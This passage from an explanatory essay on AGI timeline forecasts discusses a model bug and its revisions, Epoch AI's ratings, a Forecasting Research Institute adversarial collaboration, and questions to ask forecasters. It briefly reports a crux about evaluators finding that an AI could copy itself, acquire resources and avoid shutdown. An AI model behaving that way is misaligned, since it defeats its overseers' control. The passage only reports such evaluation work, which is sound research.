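But publishing the code didn't mean anyone had checked it. The group says hundreds of people reviewed the scenario before release, and almost a million visited the website within weeks, yet the bug in the research speed-up lasted until titotal spent a lot of spare time on the code. The simulations and pages of supporting research also made the forecast look more solid than it was. Kokotajlo later recalled that the group had first set AGI in 2027 because that was his median at the time, which he had based on general arguments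 and a very crude early version of the model. The finished model helped test and refine that date, but a casual reader could easily have thought the model had produced it. Muehlhauser's note about his table of animals prevented this kind of misunderstanding.

titotal advises people not to base life decisions on such models and to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland's reply is that people can't avoid the question. Someone deciding whether to go to law school relies on some view of AI timelines even if they refuse to put numbers on it.

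The student considering a doctorate shouldn't treat the model's median as a measurement or conclude from the model's flaws that AGI is far away. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the data, with dates for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never, and endorsed none of them.

### How the model changed

The AI Futures Model replaced the original model at the end of 2025. With Lifland's central inputs, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before reaching that level. Slower growth in computing power and staff added one year, the limited supply of computing power for experiments added another, and revised estimates of other inputs added the last. The group said these improvements to the model had changed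 its views more than new evidence about AI had.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reduced its reliance on task length, partly because nobody knew what task length an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo had wondered whether one month would be enough or whether 100 years would be required. If task length doubles every four months, AI would reach those two lengths almost three and a half years apart.

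The group's preferred method now extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled their speed, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On those estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unassisted speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Requiring a 32-fold speed-up instead would add less than four months. But the current speed-up is hard to measure, and if it were only 4%, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, the wait would be 23 months longer. The new method therefore makes the forecast depend less on an unknowable threshold and more on the current speed-up, which researchers can measure with better experiments.

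The group checked its new method against the old one and against a third based on AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident, since he had chosen the inputs without calculating the results. The group acknowledged that its members might still have unconsciously preferred inputs that confirmed their views.

Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic led the whole group to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If they are right, the original model's uncorrected date will be more accurate than the corrected one. The bug would still be an error in reasoning. Fixing an error shows what a forecaster's assumptions imply, but the assumptions can still be wrong.

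### Rating whole forecasts

Few readers have time to audit even one model. In 2023 Epoch AI reviewed the leading forecasts of transformative AI, and staff members rated how much they trusted each one. Among models based on how AI systems work, they rated Cotra's report highest. Among those that used only broad historical patterns, they preferred one by Tom Davidson with a median after 2100. Among forecasts based on judgement, they preferred one with a median of 2043 from Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent tournament record.

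The forum users whom Clarke surveyed a few months earlier had also put Cotra first, but none of the next four people on their list had produced the Davidson or Samotsvety forecast. Part of the difference arises because Clarke asked about people while Epoch AI rated pieces of work. The difference still affects the date a reader would arrive at. Someone who followed Epoch AI's ratings would give some weight to a model that put transformative AI in the next century, which a reader who followed the forum's favourite people could easily leave out.

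Epoch AI's ratings are useful because the raters had read the forecasts closely. But the ratings are still judgements. Cotra's report was rated highly, and its input for algorithmic progress still turned out to be wrong.

### Looking for the source of a disagreement

Another approach is to have people who disagree look for the reason together. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Participants read each other's arguments, discussed them and searched for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

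To test a possible crux, each side estimates how likely the event is and what it would believe if the event happened and if it didn't. The table applies this method to two invented forecasts of AGI by 2035. The crux is whether AI will independently run a successful year-long research project by 2029.

| | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of AGI by 2035 now | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
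| Probability that the project succeeds | 50% | 20% | |
| AGI by 2035 if it succeeds | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| AGI by 2035 if it doesn't | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

The average of their two estimates gives the project a 35% chance of success. The expected gap afterwards is 0.35 × 20 + 0.65 × 30 = 26.5 points, so resolving this crux would close about a third of their disagreement.

The best crux that the institute's participants identified was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the worried group and the sceptics. Their views barely changed during the project. The worried group's median probability of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

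Much of the disagreement seems to have been about how quickly AI would become dangerous once it surpassed people at most economically valuable work, and how well people would respond. Events before 2030 could do little to settle either question. Timelines don't explain the disagreement, since both groups thought AI would very probably reach that level by 2100. Lack of effort doesn't explain it well either, because both had spent weeks on each other's arguments. Disagreements about AGI dates may be easier to narrow, because a forecast of AGI by 2030 implies more about the next few years than a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 does. The collaboration was also small, and its organisers chose people with strongly opposed views.

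### Questions for a forecaster who has published nothing

A non-specialist can use the same methods in conversation. The questions below work equally well for someone who says AGI will arrive by 2029 and someone who says it won't arrive before 2060.

| Question | What a good answer shows | What a poor answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| What would have to happen for you to say that your forecast came true? | Whether the date is comparable with other people's | The forecaster may change the milestone later |
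| By which years do you give it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance? | How much probability falls outside the year they usually mention | They may have a favourite year but no distribution |
| Which assumption matters most, and what would your median be without it? | What the student should watch, and how far to adjust if it fails | They may have chosen the date before the reasons |
| Is that assumption based on data, on someone else's opinion or on a hunch? | How much the student can check, and whether the source is already on their list | They may not know where their view came from |
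| What did you believe before you looked into this? | Whether the research changed their mind | They may have looked only for support |
| What do you expect in the next year that someone with a very different date doesn't? | A prediction that will help to show who is right | Short-range successes won't say much about their date |
| If you can't share your evidence, which way does it push you, and when might it become public? | How to allow for the secret, and when to check | Confidentiality may be covering for a lack of evidence |

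Suppose an engineer at an AI company tells a student that AGI will arrive by 2029. The student asks which assumption matters most. The engineer says it is that AI will soon be able to run experiments without supervision, and that without this assumption the median would be 2036. The student still can't judge whether the assumption is true, but now knows that dropping it would delay the forecast by at least seven years. If the engineer says instead that nothing could move the date by more than a few months, the student should doubt that the engineer has tested the forecast, since changing a single input can shift the forecast of the most detailed published model by two decades.

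Forecasters with good tacit judgement may do badly on the questions about assumptions, and a fluent speaker can invent answers to most of the list. Bluffing about the coming year is much harder, because the student can write down the engineer's prediction, ask a sceptic for a probability of the same event, and compare both with what happens.
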